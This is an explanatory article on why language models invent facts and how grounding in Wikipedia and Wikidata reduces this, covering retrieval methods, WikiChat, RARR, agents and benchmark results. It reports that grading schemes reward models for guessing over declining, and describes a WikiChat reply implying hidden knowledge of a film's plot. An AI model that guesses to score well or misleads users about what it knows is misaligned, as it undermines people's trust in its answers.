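# Grounding language model answers in encyclopedias: effects on invented facts and on inventive ideas

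## Why do language models invent facts, and what is grounding?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is wrong. An invented fact, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a statement about the world that a model presents as true but that is false or has no basis. One of the main remedies is grounding, in which a developer gives the model source text, often passages from an encyclopedia such as Wikipedia, and requires it to base its answer on that text.

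For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### How prediction produces false statements

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. When someone later asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, without looking anything up.

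Pretraining also doesn't mark any sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses pet photographs to explain why models invent facts. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labeled pictures. If the labels are the pets' birthdays instead, the program fails however good it is, because nothing in a picture predicts a birthday. Spelling is like the cat and dog labels, while obscure facts are like the birthdays, so a model can give the wrong date for a treaty in an otherwise faultless sentence.

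Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this into a theorem. They treat the model as a judge of validity: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold, and rejects it otherwise. They then test the judge on an even mix of true statements and random plausible errors. The bound is

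error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates, and pretraining itself pushes δ towards zero. So if a model cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones, it will also write wrong ones. In a simplified setting the error rate comes out at roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training: if 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities turn up constantly, and models rarely miss them. All this holds even when the training text contains no errors.

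Whether invention is inevitable depends on what counts as a failure. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that for any list of models, one can construct a set of correct answers on which every model in the list fails at least once. Their proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, and point out that a question-and-answer database never invents anything if it declines every question outside its list. The second definition is the useful one for building a grounded system, because such a system should decline to answer when its source doesn't contain the answer.

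### Parametric memory and its thin places

Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights alone, without consulting a source. This memory is uneven, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes training text as following a steep power law, in which a few subjects fill much of the text and most knowledge appears rarely. A tail topic is a subject that few people read or write about. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by the ChatGPT of that year against Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

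Newer models have stored most rare facts, at least within Wikipedia's range, but often fail to recall them. Such figures had usually been read as showing that the facts were never stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the missing word and let it continue, or put the question directly after that text. To test recall, they asked plain questions in two wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to produce a quarter to a third of them. Rarity hurt recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5%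 of those from the least-viewed, but it could directly recall only 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts, respectively. Reasoning before answering recovered much of the loss, and a larger share of it for rare facts.

This finding conflicts less with the one-off theorem than it may seem to. The theorem concerns facts that appear only once in training, such as a birthday in a single local obituary. Few of Wikipedia's facts can be that rare, because other websites copy it so heavily. The finding suggests that a supplied passage can help even where the model already holds the fact, because the model no longer needs to recall it.

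A more obvious gap in a model's knowledge is recent events, because its weights stop changing when training ends. Zamani, Diaz and colleagues (2022) noted in *Retrieval-Enhanced Machine Learning* that constant retraining is impractical for a fast-moving field such as news. A model with no information about last week's election can still name a winner.

### Why models guess instead of declining

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the raw predictor into an assistant and, among other things, to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this goal. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance, for example, is worth a tenth of a point on average.

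OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

The same incentive can lead developers to reject a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had four models from late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline when the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while a score that subtracts a point for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who measured only accuracy would reject the method. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected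 score only when the model is more than 75% confident. The experiment establishes that the incentive exists, and it is reasonable to infer, though not established, that developers have trained their models in response to it. Human raters add another pressure because they tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes.

Models from late 2026 recall more facts, and some decline to answer far more readily. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. That figure understates how often the model is right in ordinary use, because the firm had removed the questions that most models already got right. The test also measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it did not get a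 question right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest such hallucination rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the first two places on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Open-ended generation

Most of these tests have one correct answer per question. Open-ended generation, such as conversation, essays or lists of ideas, is harder to check because it has no single correct answer and one response makes many claims. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined averaged almost 35 claims each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Paying people to check one biography cost about $4.

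Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each of the 35 claims in a biography had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about half of such biographies would be free of error. In practice the claims are not independent. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of a biography, probably because common facts such as nationality and profession come first and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

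### Why the source is so often Wikipedia

Grounding makes a model rely for its facts on a text that people can read, rather than on its weights. The most common form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to the request and the model writes its answer with those passages as input. Zamani and colleagues saw early on that this lets an editor update the document collection without retraining the model and lets a reader trace an answer back to a document. Grounding does not stop models from guessing, though. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

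Any trustworthy text can be used for grounding, and hospitals and law firms use their own. For general knowledge, researchers use Wikipedia. The English edition alone has about seven million articles, which volunteers continually revise. The site's rules require a published source for anything a reader is likely to challenge, so readers can often trace a claim through an article to a newspaper or book. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, also regularly publishes complete downloadable copies, called dumps, so a laboratory can use one fixed version and others can repeat its experiment on the same text.

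Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia for their biographies because it covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself. Another reason, given by Calderon and colleagues, is that developers are likely to favour it as training text. That suited their study of memory, but it complicates studies of grounding, because a model that answers correctly when given a Wikipedia passage might have answered correctly without it.

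### Truth, support and faithfulness

A supported claim is a single statement that the source text backs, whether or not the source is right. A claim can therefore be supported but false, or true but unsupported. For example, a short source article on *Pride and Prejudice* might name Jane Austen as the author, misprint the publication year, 1813, as 1831, and leave out how she wrote the book.

| | Supported by the article | Not supported by the article |
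|---|---|---|
| **True** | Jane Austen wrote the novel. | Austen finished a first draft in 1797. |
| **False** | The novel came out in 1831. | Charles Dickens wrote the novel. |

The draft and Dickens examples follow Alansari and Luqman (2025), who stress in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that material absent from a source may still be accurate. As a real counterpart to the misprint, Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose prose said Sajid Nadiadwala had won several debut-director awards for the film *Kick*, while a table in the same article listed one.

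Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the text supplied to the model. If that text gives a date as 1831 when the correct date is 1813, an answer that repeats the error is still faithful, while one that corrects it from parametric memory is not. Support is agreement with the text used to check the answer, which may differ from the text the model received. Min and colleagues checked the search-based system PerplexityAI against Wikipedia, although it drew on results from the wider web. A false sentence copied from a web page would be faithful to that page but unsupported by Wikipedia.

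Factual precision puts a number on support. It is the share of an answer's separate claims that the chosen source supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

If an answer makes 20 claims and the source supports 17 of them, its factual precision is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%. Suppose the 17 supported claims are true and, of the other three, two are false and one is true but absent from the source. Then 90% of the answer is true, and factual precision is five points lower because the source omits one fact. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. It also does not count what an answer leaves out, so a short answer with only safe claims can score well.

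### Invented facts and inventive ideas

An invented fact can be false because it makes a claim about the world. An inventive idea proposes something, such as a design, a plot or a policy, and may be dull, impractical or brilliant, but it can't be false while it is only a proposal. Alansari and Luqman distinguish the two partly by intention, since people ask for creative output but not for errors. They acknowledge that the distinction is less clear in brainstorming, where a hallucination may be welcome.

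One sentence can contain both an invented fact and an inventive idea. Suppose someone asks a model for ways to help commuters, and it writes, "Libraries in Oslo have lent umbrellas since 1911, so your city could let anyone with a library card borrow one at a bus stop." If no record of the Oslo scheme exists, the first half is an invented fact, and a check against an encyclopedia should catch it. The second half is a proposal that the city could still consider, although with less evidence that it would work. Applying the same check to the whole sentence would remove the proposal too, because an encyclopedia has no entry for a scheme that nobody has tried.

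## How does a system tie its answers to an encyclopedia?

Much of the work on encyclopedia-grounded conversation goes back to an experiment in which people based their own replies on Wikipedia. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) paired crowdworkers to chat about one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger. In each pair, an "apprentice" played a curious learner and talked with a "wizard", who could see Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had found using the latest turns of the conversation. Before each reply, the wizard clicked on the one sentence the reply would draw on, or on "no sentence used".

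Dinan and colleagues used most of the resulting 22,311 dialogues to train models to play the wizard. Each model had to search Wikipedia, choose a sentence and write a reply based on it. The best model chose the same sentence as the wizard only about a quarter of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice, though another sentence may often have worked as well. Wizards could also add things that no sentence supported, so the models learned from some ungrounded replies.

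Later systems still search, select and write, but they do each of these differently.

### Cutting articles into passages

Only a few sentences of a long article are relevant to any one question, so developers cut articles into short passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, started from the English Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018. They removed tables, lists and infoboxes (the fact panels beside many articles) and cut the remaining prose into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. They put the article's title in front of each passage, which helps because a passage from the middle of a biography may refer to its subject only as "she".

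This method can split an explanation across two blocks, and a fact that appears only in a table never reaches the model. Karpukhin and colleagues still got better results from fixed-length blocks than from natural paragraphs.

### Finding the relevant passages

The older way to search is by keyword. The standard method, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the query. A word counts for more if it is rare in the collection or frequent in the passage, and the formula corrects for passage length. Keyword search fails when the question and the passage use different words. In an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, someone asks who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, but the useful passage calls Sauron a "villain".

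Dense retrieval gets around this by comparing meanings. An encoder, a small neural network, turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in this system). Karpukhin and colleagues trained one encoder for questions, E_Q, and another for passages, E_P. The similarity of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of their vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The program scores a passage against a question by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of their vectors and adding the results. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (2, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 against a passage at (3, 1) and 2×0 + 1×4 = 4 against a passage at (0, 4), so the first passage would rank higher.

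The encoders have to learn which texts belong together. In training, each question comes with one passage that answers it, p⁺, and several that don't, p⁻. The training program adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

The loss falls as the right passage's score rises above the others. Most of the wrong passages are the right passages for other questions in the same batch, which saves computation. Karpukhin and colleagues also added one harder wrong passage per question, which BM25 ranked highly but which lacked the answer. Trained on only 1,000 questions, their system beat BM25 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

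A passage's vector doesn't depend on the question, so a computer can encode all 21 million passages in advance and store the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the computer encodes only the question and finds the passages with the nearest vectors. This system usually returns between 20 and 100 passages, a number called k.

On Natural Questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2% for dense retrieval. SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried adding the two scores, which helped on some question sets and slightly hurt on others.

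A second round of ranking can improve the list. The dense method encodes the question and the passage separately, while a cross-encoder processes them together and can relate every word of one to every word of the other. A cross-encoder is too slow to run on millions of passages, so a developer can use the dense method to find a short list and the cross-encoder to reorder it. *A Multi-level Distillation based Dense Passage Retrieval Model* (2023) describes this combination.

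Even a good writing model can only use what the search finds. With dense retrieval, more than a fifth of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset still had no answer in any of the 20 passages retrieved.

### The original RAG formula

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. They joined the dense retriever to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, tiny by present standards. Write x for the request, z for a passage and y for an answer. The probability that the system gives answer y is

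p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

The first factor, p(z|x), is the retriever's weight for passage z. It comes from the similarity scores, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The second factor, p(y|x,z), is the probability that BART generates y given the request and that one passage. The sum runs over only the top few passages (five or ten in training), because the rest would contribute almost nothing.

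Suppose someone asks when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, and the retriever finds two passages. The first is about the novel and has a weight of 0.7. The second is about a film version and has a weight of 0.3. After reading the first, BART gives the answer "1813" a probability of 0.8, and after reading the second, 0.1. Then

p("1813") = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59

If the retriever had swapped the weights, the result would have been 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The model would probably have given a different answer from the same two passages.

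This version assumes that one passage lies behind the whole answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a per-token variant, which mixes the passages afresh for every token:

p(y|x) = Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Here y_i is the i-th token of the answer, and Π means multiplying the results for all the tokens. This variant suits answers that combine facts from different passages. For example, with the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first passage might give the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second passage might give them 0.1 and 0.9. Under the whole-answer formula, each passage gives the answer a probability of 0.09, so the weighted total is also 0.09. Under the per-token formula, the first token gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the second gets 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, which multiply to about 0.22.

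Lewis and colleagues trained the two parts together, using pairs of questions and answers that didn't label the right passage. If a passage helped BART produce the correct answer, training raised that passage's weight. They left the passage encoder fixed because changing it would have required encoding all 21 million passages again.

The formula lets retrieved passages influence the answer, but the answer can also draw on what the model learned in training. When Lewis and colleagues had the system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, it no longer mattered which passage it used. BART alone, given the words "The Sun", completed the title from parametric memory. On Natural Questions, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system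 still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage. It does improve accuracy, but readers cannot trace those answers to a retrieved passage.

### Passages in the prompt

Most current systems omit the sum. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a program encodes the documents in advance, encodes the query when it arrives, finds the top k passages, joins them to the query and gives the combined text to a language model. The developer usually adds an instruction to answer only from the passages. The procedure works with any model, including commercial ones whose weights the developer can't change.

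The model now reads all the passages together instead of one at a time, so it can compare them. But the retriever's weights, 0.7 and 0.3 in the *Pride and Prejudice* example, no longer enter the calculation, so nothing outside the model sets the balance between the passages. How closely the answer keeps to the passages depends on the wording of the instruction and on how well the model has been trained to follow such instructions.

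### Checking after writing

The 2020 system and its successors retrieve text before generating an answer. This design is simple, but the model may still produce an unsupported answer when the search finds nothing useful.

The opposite design lets the model write freely, then looks for evidence and corrects the text. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) does this with PaLM, a Google language model of the time. The system searches the web through Google, but the same steps would work on an encyclopedia. One worked example starts from a statement that people's noses switch between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep.

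PaLM first writes questions that cover each part of the statement, such as how often nostrils switch. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages, slides a four-sentence window across them and keeps the most relevant snippet. PaLM then compares the answer implied by the statement with the answer in the snippet. Here the snippet gives about two hours, so PaLM identifies "45 minutes" as the error and changes it to "2 hours", leaving the rest of the statement as it was. The system then attaches up to five snippets as a report for the reader.

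Gao and colleagues wanted the edits to be small. Replacing a text with a copy of the retrieved page could earn a perfect score for support, so they also measured preservation, which is roughly the share of the original characters that survive. They set preservation to zero if an edit changed what the text was meant to do. Changing 20 characters in a 200-character text gives a score of 0.9. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the text's length.

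This design keeps the model's fluency and can be added to any model's output. However, the system changes a claim only when it detects a disagreement with a web source, so an invented fact that no web page mentions can remain. It also needs a draft worth correcting, and a model trained on no news of an event will write little about it that can be kept. Research on the approach has continued, and *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) used RARR as a point of comparison.

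### WikiChat: both designs together

*WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) combined the two designs in a chatbot based on the English Wikipedia. The chatbot retrieves passages, separately has a language model write from memory, checks what the model wrote and builds the reply from the material that remains. The same model does the reading and writing at every stage, with a different instruction each time and usually a few worked examples. The researchers built versions on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA.

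Suppose that in mid-2023 a user asks when the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa last erupted. (The evidence about the volcano and the refuted claim come from one of the worked examples in WikiChat's instructions.)

1. The model writes a search query, "last eruption of Mauna Loa", and notes which date the results should have. It can choose "recent", a particular year or "none", and here it chooses "recent".
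2. The search program looks through passages of at most 120 words, title included, and reorders the best matches by date. It passes three to the model, which copies out the relevant parts as bullet points: Mauna Loa began erupting on 27 November 2022, and its previous eruption was in March 1984. If a passage turns out to be about another volcano, the model discards it.
3. Without seeing those passages, the model also answers the user from parametric memory. It writes that the last eruption started on 25 March 1984, that the 1984 eruption lasted about three weeks, and that it closed the local schools.
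4. The model splits this answer into three claims, each worded so that it makes sense alone. The search program fetches two evidence passages for each claim.
5. The model compares each claim with its evidence and gives one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The evidence refutes the first claim, because the volcano erupted again in 2022. It supports the second, because the 1984 eruption ran from 25 March to 15 April. The passages contain nothing about schools, so the third gets "not enough information". Only the second claim survives.
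6. The model drafts a reply from the bullet points and the surviving claim: Mauna Loa last erupted in November 2022, and the eruption before that, in 1984, lasted about three weeks.
7. The model scores the draft from 0 to 100 for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of time, then rewrites it in the light of those scores.

WikiChat's checking rule is stricter than RARR's. RARR keeps a claim unless the evidence contradicts it, whereas WikiChat drops a claim unless the evidence fully supports it. The claim about schools would probably survive RARR's check but not WikiChat's. WikiChat's rule also discards true claims. A claim is marked "not enough information" when two short passages don't settle it, but the proof may be in a third passage or in a table that the system never indexed.

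The free answer in stage 3 helps with requests that no passage answers. Semnani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether Apple will stay a big player in technology. GPT-4 can assemble an answer from the company's finances, customers and new products, and WikiChat can then check each part. In the GPT-4 version, 27% of the claims in the final replies came from free answers checked this way. That version was far more accurate than GPT-4 alone, though several times slower.

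If the search finds nothing relevant and no claim passes the fact check, WikiChat skips the draft and sends the sentence "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the last stage, where the model adapts it to the conversation. This prevents the model from writing a full answer with nothing to base it on.

However, the adaptation can go wrong, and nothing checks what it adds because it is the last stage, after the fact-check. When a user asked which ethical dilemmas the characters face in the film *M3GAN*, the search found nothing. The final reply said that the film does raise ethical questions about AI, then added "I don't want to spoil the plot". Semnani and colleagues present this as an example of the system admitting that it doesn't know, but a user would more likely conclude that it knew the plot and was withholding it.

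### Grounding in structured facts

Prose is not the only form that encyclopedic knowledge takes. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores it as separate statements that link one entity to another through a property. Volunteers maintain it, and it covers more than 100 million entities. Every entity and property has a number. In an example from State Library Victoria (2025), France is Q142, the property "capital" is P36 and Paris is Q90. A program asks for France's capital in a query language called SPARQL:

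`SELECT ?capital WHERE { wd:Q142 wdt:P36 ?capital . }`

A system that uses Wikidata for grounding has the language model translate the user's question into a database query, runs the query, and has the model put the result into words. The result might be an identifier such as Q90, which stands for Paris. Results are exact, and many Wikidata statements include references. A query can also count, sort and combine conditions, which is hard to do by reading passages. Wikidata can't supply explanations or narrative, though, so it suits a question about a date better than one about the causes of a war.

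The translation into SPARQL is the weak point. According to *Wikidata MCP*, a Wikimedia session at the 2026 Wikimania conference, models often write queries that are grammatically correct but based on a wrong idea of how Wikidata arranges its data. They also invent identifiers. This can be more misleading than an error message, because a query with the wrong identifier may still run and return a true fact about something else.

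Developers therefore give the model real identifiers before it writes the query. The system in *OmniRetrieval* (2026) links the things named in a question to their Wikidata identifiers. For each one, it lists the 30 properties whose names best match the question. It also lists some query templates. For a question that mentions Delta Air Lines and a periodical, the list of properties includes P2813, "house publication". The model has to choose from the list and fill in a template.

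Another approach is to let the model look things up as it works. WikidataCon (2025) introduced a Wikidata server with tools that let a model search for entities by keyword or meaning, look up the available properties, check how entities relate, and run the finished query. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. To support search by meaning, Wikimedia Deutschland converts Wikidata's statements into vectors, as dense retrieval does with passages. The model can then find an entity even when the user doesn't know its exact name.

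Several systems from 2026 test an answer before returning it. *KGVoyager* (2026) instructs the model not to return a query until it has verified that the query is correct and that the results answer the question. The method also works outside general knowledge. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came first of eight in a contest for translating questions into queries and already answers questions over public bioinformatics databases.

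Training data for such systems used to come largely from templates. *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026) instead starts from queries that people sent to Wikidata. A model explores the database to work out what each query was for, repairs the query if necessary, runs it and writes the question it answers.

### Agents that choose when to look

In all the designs built on passages, the developer fixes the order of steps. In an agent, the model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, which may be another search or the final answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats agentic RAG separately from "one-shot retrieval".

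Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, argues that a fixed pipeline retrieves passages even when the question has nothing to do with the collection, and that models now use tools reliably enough to decide for themselves whether to retrieve. But an agent that receives only isolated passages cannot tell whether the collection lacks the answer or the query was badly worded. Wu proposes arranging the collection so that an agent can browse it. The agent first reads a short description of the collection, then an index with one sentence on each document, then a document's summary, and only then the full text. If the question falls outside the collection's scope, the agent stops.

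Wu tried this with the model DeepSeek-Flash on 200 questions about 6,221 help-centre articles from the website builder Wix. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers scored 0.889 for agreement with the reference answers and 0.810 for faithfulness to the documents the agent had read. The test was small, had no fixed pipeline for comparison, and relied on another model to judge the answers, so it shows little more than that the method can work.

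Letting an agent choose whether to consult the encyclopedia also weakens the tie to the source. If the model predicts that it can answer without a lookup, it may skip the search and answer from parametric memory alone. A developer who needs a source for every claim must still require a lookup or check the answer afterwards.

Developers also train models to search. Search-R1, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model reasons, searches and reasons again over several rounds. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) reports that excluding the retrieved text from the training calculation helps keep training stable, and that agents that search without a plan can lose track of the task or repeat searches. Work in this area is moving quickly, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey from November, already cites a Search-R2.

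In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) gave agents 13 functions for exploring a fixed copy of Wikidata with about 48 million entities. One of their questions is which race took place at the Circuit de Monaco and belonged to the 1986 Formula One season. A single query can find the races at the circuit and the events of the season, then return what appears in both. The question becomes much harder when it describes the circuit only as a street circuit for car racing, because the agent must find candidate circuits, look at the races held on each and compare them. Some of the questions require a chain of up to ten such steps.

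The agents could not use invented identifiers, because the software refused any call with a number that had not appeared in the question or in an earlier result. The amount of material they had to read limited them more, since one step from a well-connected entity can return thousands of links. Chenene and colleagues therefore compared two ways of handling results. In the first, every result went straight into the conversation. In the second, the agent wrote Python code that called the functions, stored the results and printed only selected parts.

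| | Results in the conversation | Results stored by code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, one-entity questions | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| gpt-6-luna, multi-step questions | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one-entity questions | 40 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, multi-step questions | 20 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

With code, gpt-6-luna averaged 15,575 database calls per multi-step question, against 13 without it, while reading only slightly more text. Both models reached the right entity more often. When they reached it, they answered correctly about as often as before, so the gain came from searching further, not from reading better. Because the two methods allowed such different numbers of calls, the experiment can't separate the benefit of storing results from that of making more calls. Anyone can download the better of the two models, Qwen3.8-27B, and run it on a single graphics processor.

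The agents in the experiment had no equivalent of WikiChat's "I'm not sure". Their instructions were that every question had an answer and that they should continue until they found it. With either method, gpt-6-luna answered all 50 multi-step questions, and most of its answers were wrong.

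## How much does grounding cut invented facts, and what does it cost?

The first system called retrieval-augmented generation answered single questions. Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory extended the method to dialogue in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) and measured how much it reduced invented facts. They trained BART, the small language model used in that first system, on the Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues. One version replied using only what was stored in its parameters, while the others first retrieved passages from all of Wikipedia.

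Researchers at the laboratory then judged 100 replies to conversations on topics that the training dialogues had not covered, recording whether any part of a reply was false or mixed up different facts. Such errors appeared in 68.2% of replies without retrieval and 7.9% with the best retrieval design. When a user called the French footballer Thierry Henry a favourite player, BART without retrieval replied that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. A grounded version gave the right year, 1977, and the right country.

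Supplying more passages raised error rates. The best design used five passages, and its error rate rose to 19.8% when it received 25. A second design's error rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%.

The overall drop is far too large to be due to chance, but BART was a weak model. Only 34.1% of its ungrounded replies contained any correct knowledge, so almost any decent source would have helped. The judges also worked in the laboratory that built the systems.

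### WikiChat against GPT-4

By 2023 a model such as GPT-4 could talk accurately about Barack Obama without looking anything up. Semnani and colleagues argued that the usual tests, which stick to familiar subjects, would therefore miss most of the benefit of grounding. They tested WikiChat, which both retrieves from Wikipedia and checks the model's own claims against it, on three groups of topics:

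- Head topics had the most-viewed Wikipedia articles, such as those on Obama, the musician Sting and Gmail.
- Tail topics had articles with fewer than 1,000 views, such as the one on the Last Tycoon Stakes, a horse race.
- Recent topics had the most-edited articles of early 2023, after the models' training data ended.

Each system held 60 conversations, 20 per group, with five replies per conversation. GPT-4 played the user and saw only the article's title and first sentence, so that it would ask questions like a curious person who knew little about the subject. A program split the replies into separate claims and fetched evidence from Wikipedia, and three crowdworkers judged each of the 5,974 claims across all the systems. The resulting score, which Semnani and colleagues call factual accuracy, is factual precision with Wikipedia as the chosen source.

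| Topics | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat using GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Tail | 56.0% | 94.6% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% |

Head topics left little room for improvement. Grounding reduced the share of unsupported claims from 44.0% to 5.4% on tail topics and from 52.5% to 1.5% on recent topics. GPT-4's score on recent topics would have been even lower if the simulated user had not sometimes asked about older background.

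WikiChat also improved weaker models. It raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 61.4% to 89.2%. A version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters went from 40.9% to 91.1% after Semnani and colleagues trained it on conversations from the GPT-4 version of WikiChat. This small model with Wikipedia was 25 points more accurate than GPT-4 without it.

Simulated users may be easier to satisfy than real ones, so Semnani and colleagues also recruited 40 people to chat about a recent topic of their choice. Each person talked to either WikiChat or GPT-4, without knowing which. WikiChat's claims were 97.9% accurate and GPT-4's were 42.9% accurate, but users' ratings were much closer, at 3.8 out of 5 for WikiChat and 3.4 for GPT-4. Some people who praised GPT-4 hadn't noticed that it had told them plausible falsehoods. A developer who relied on user ratings would have underestimated the difference in accuracy.

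### Wikipedia as source and judge

The crowdworkers checked claims against Wikipedia, the same source WikiChat drew on. If GPT-4 had stated a true fact about the Last Tycoon Stakes that appeared only in a racing newspaper, its score would have dropped. WikiChat would have deleted that fact before any judge saw it. The score also doesn't separate claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims that don't appear there.

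When crowdworkers found too little evidence for a claim, Semnani and colleagues searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves, so that a claim would not be counted as invented because of a poor search. True facts missing from Wikipedia could still be counted as invented.

The bias probably matters most on tail topics, where articles are short and other sources may contain more information. On head topics, it can explain at most the 5.1% of GPT-4's claims that failed. It probably doesn't explain much of the gap on recent topics either, because GPT-4 had no training text about those events, so its claims about them were guesses. The large gain on recent events therefore seems reliable, but an unknown part of the 38.6-point gain on tail topics may come from the choice of judge.

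The test also doesn't cover subjects that have no article, since every topic started from one. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found more hallucination about people and things without Wikipedia pages.

### Other faults of claim-by-claim scoring

Checking claims by hand is slow, so most researchers use a program. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions for Fan and colleagues. According to Semnani and colleagues, the best automatic checker in the 2023 biography study, FActScore, misjudged 13% of individual claims. That error rate is larger than the 8-point difference between the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 versions of WikiChat.

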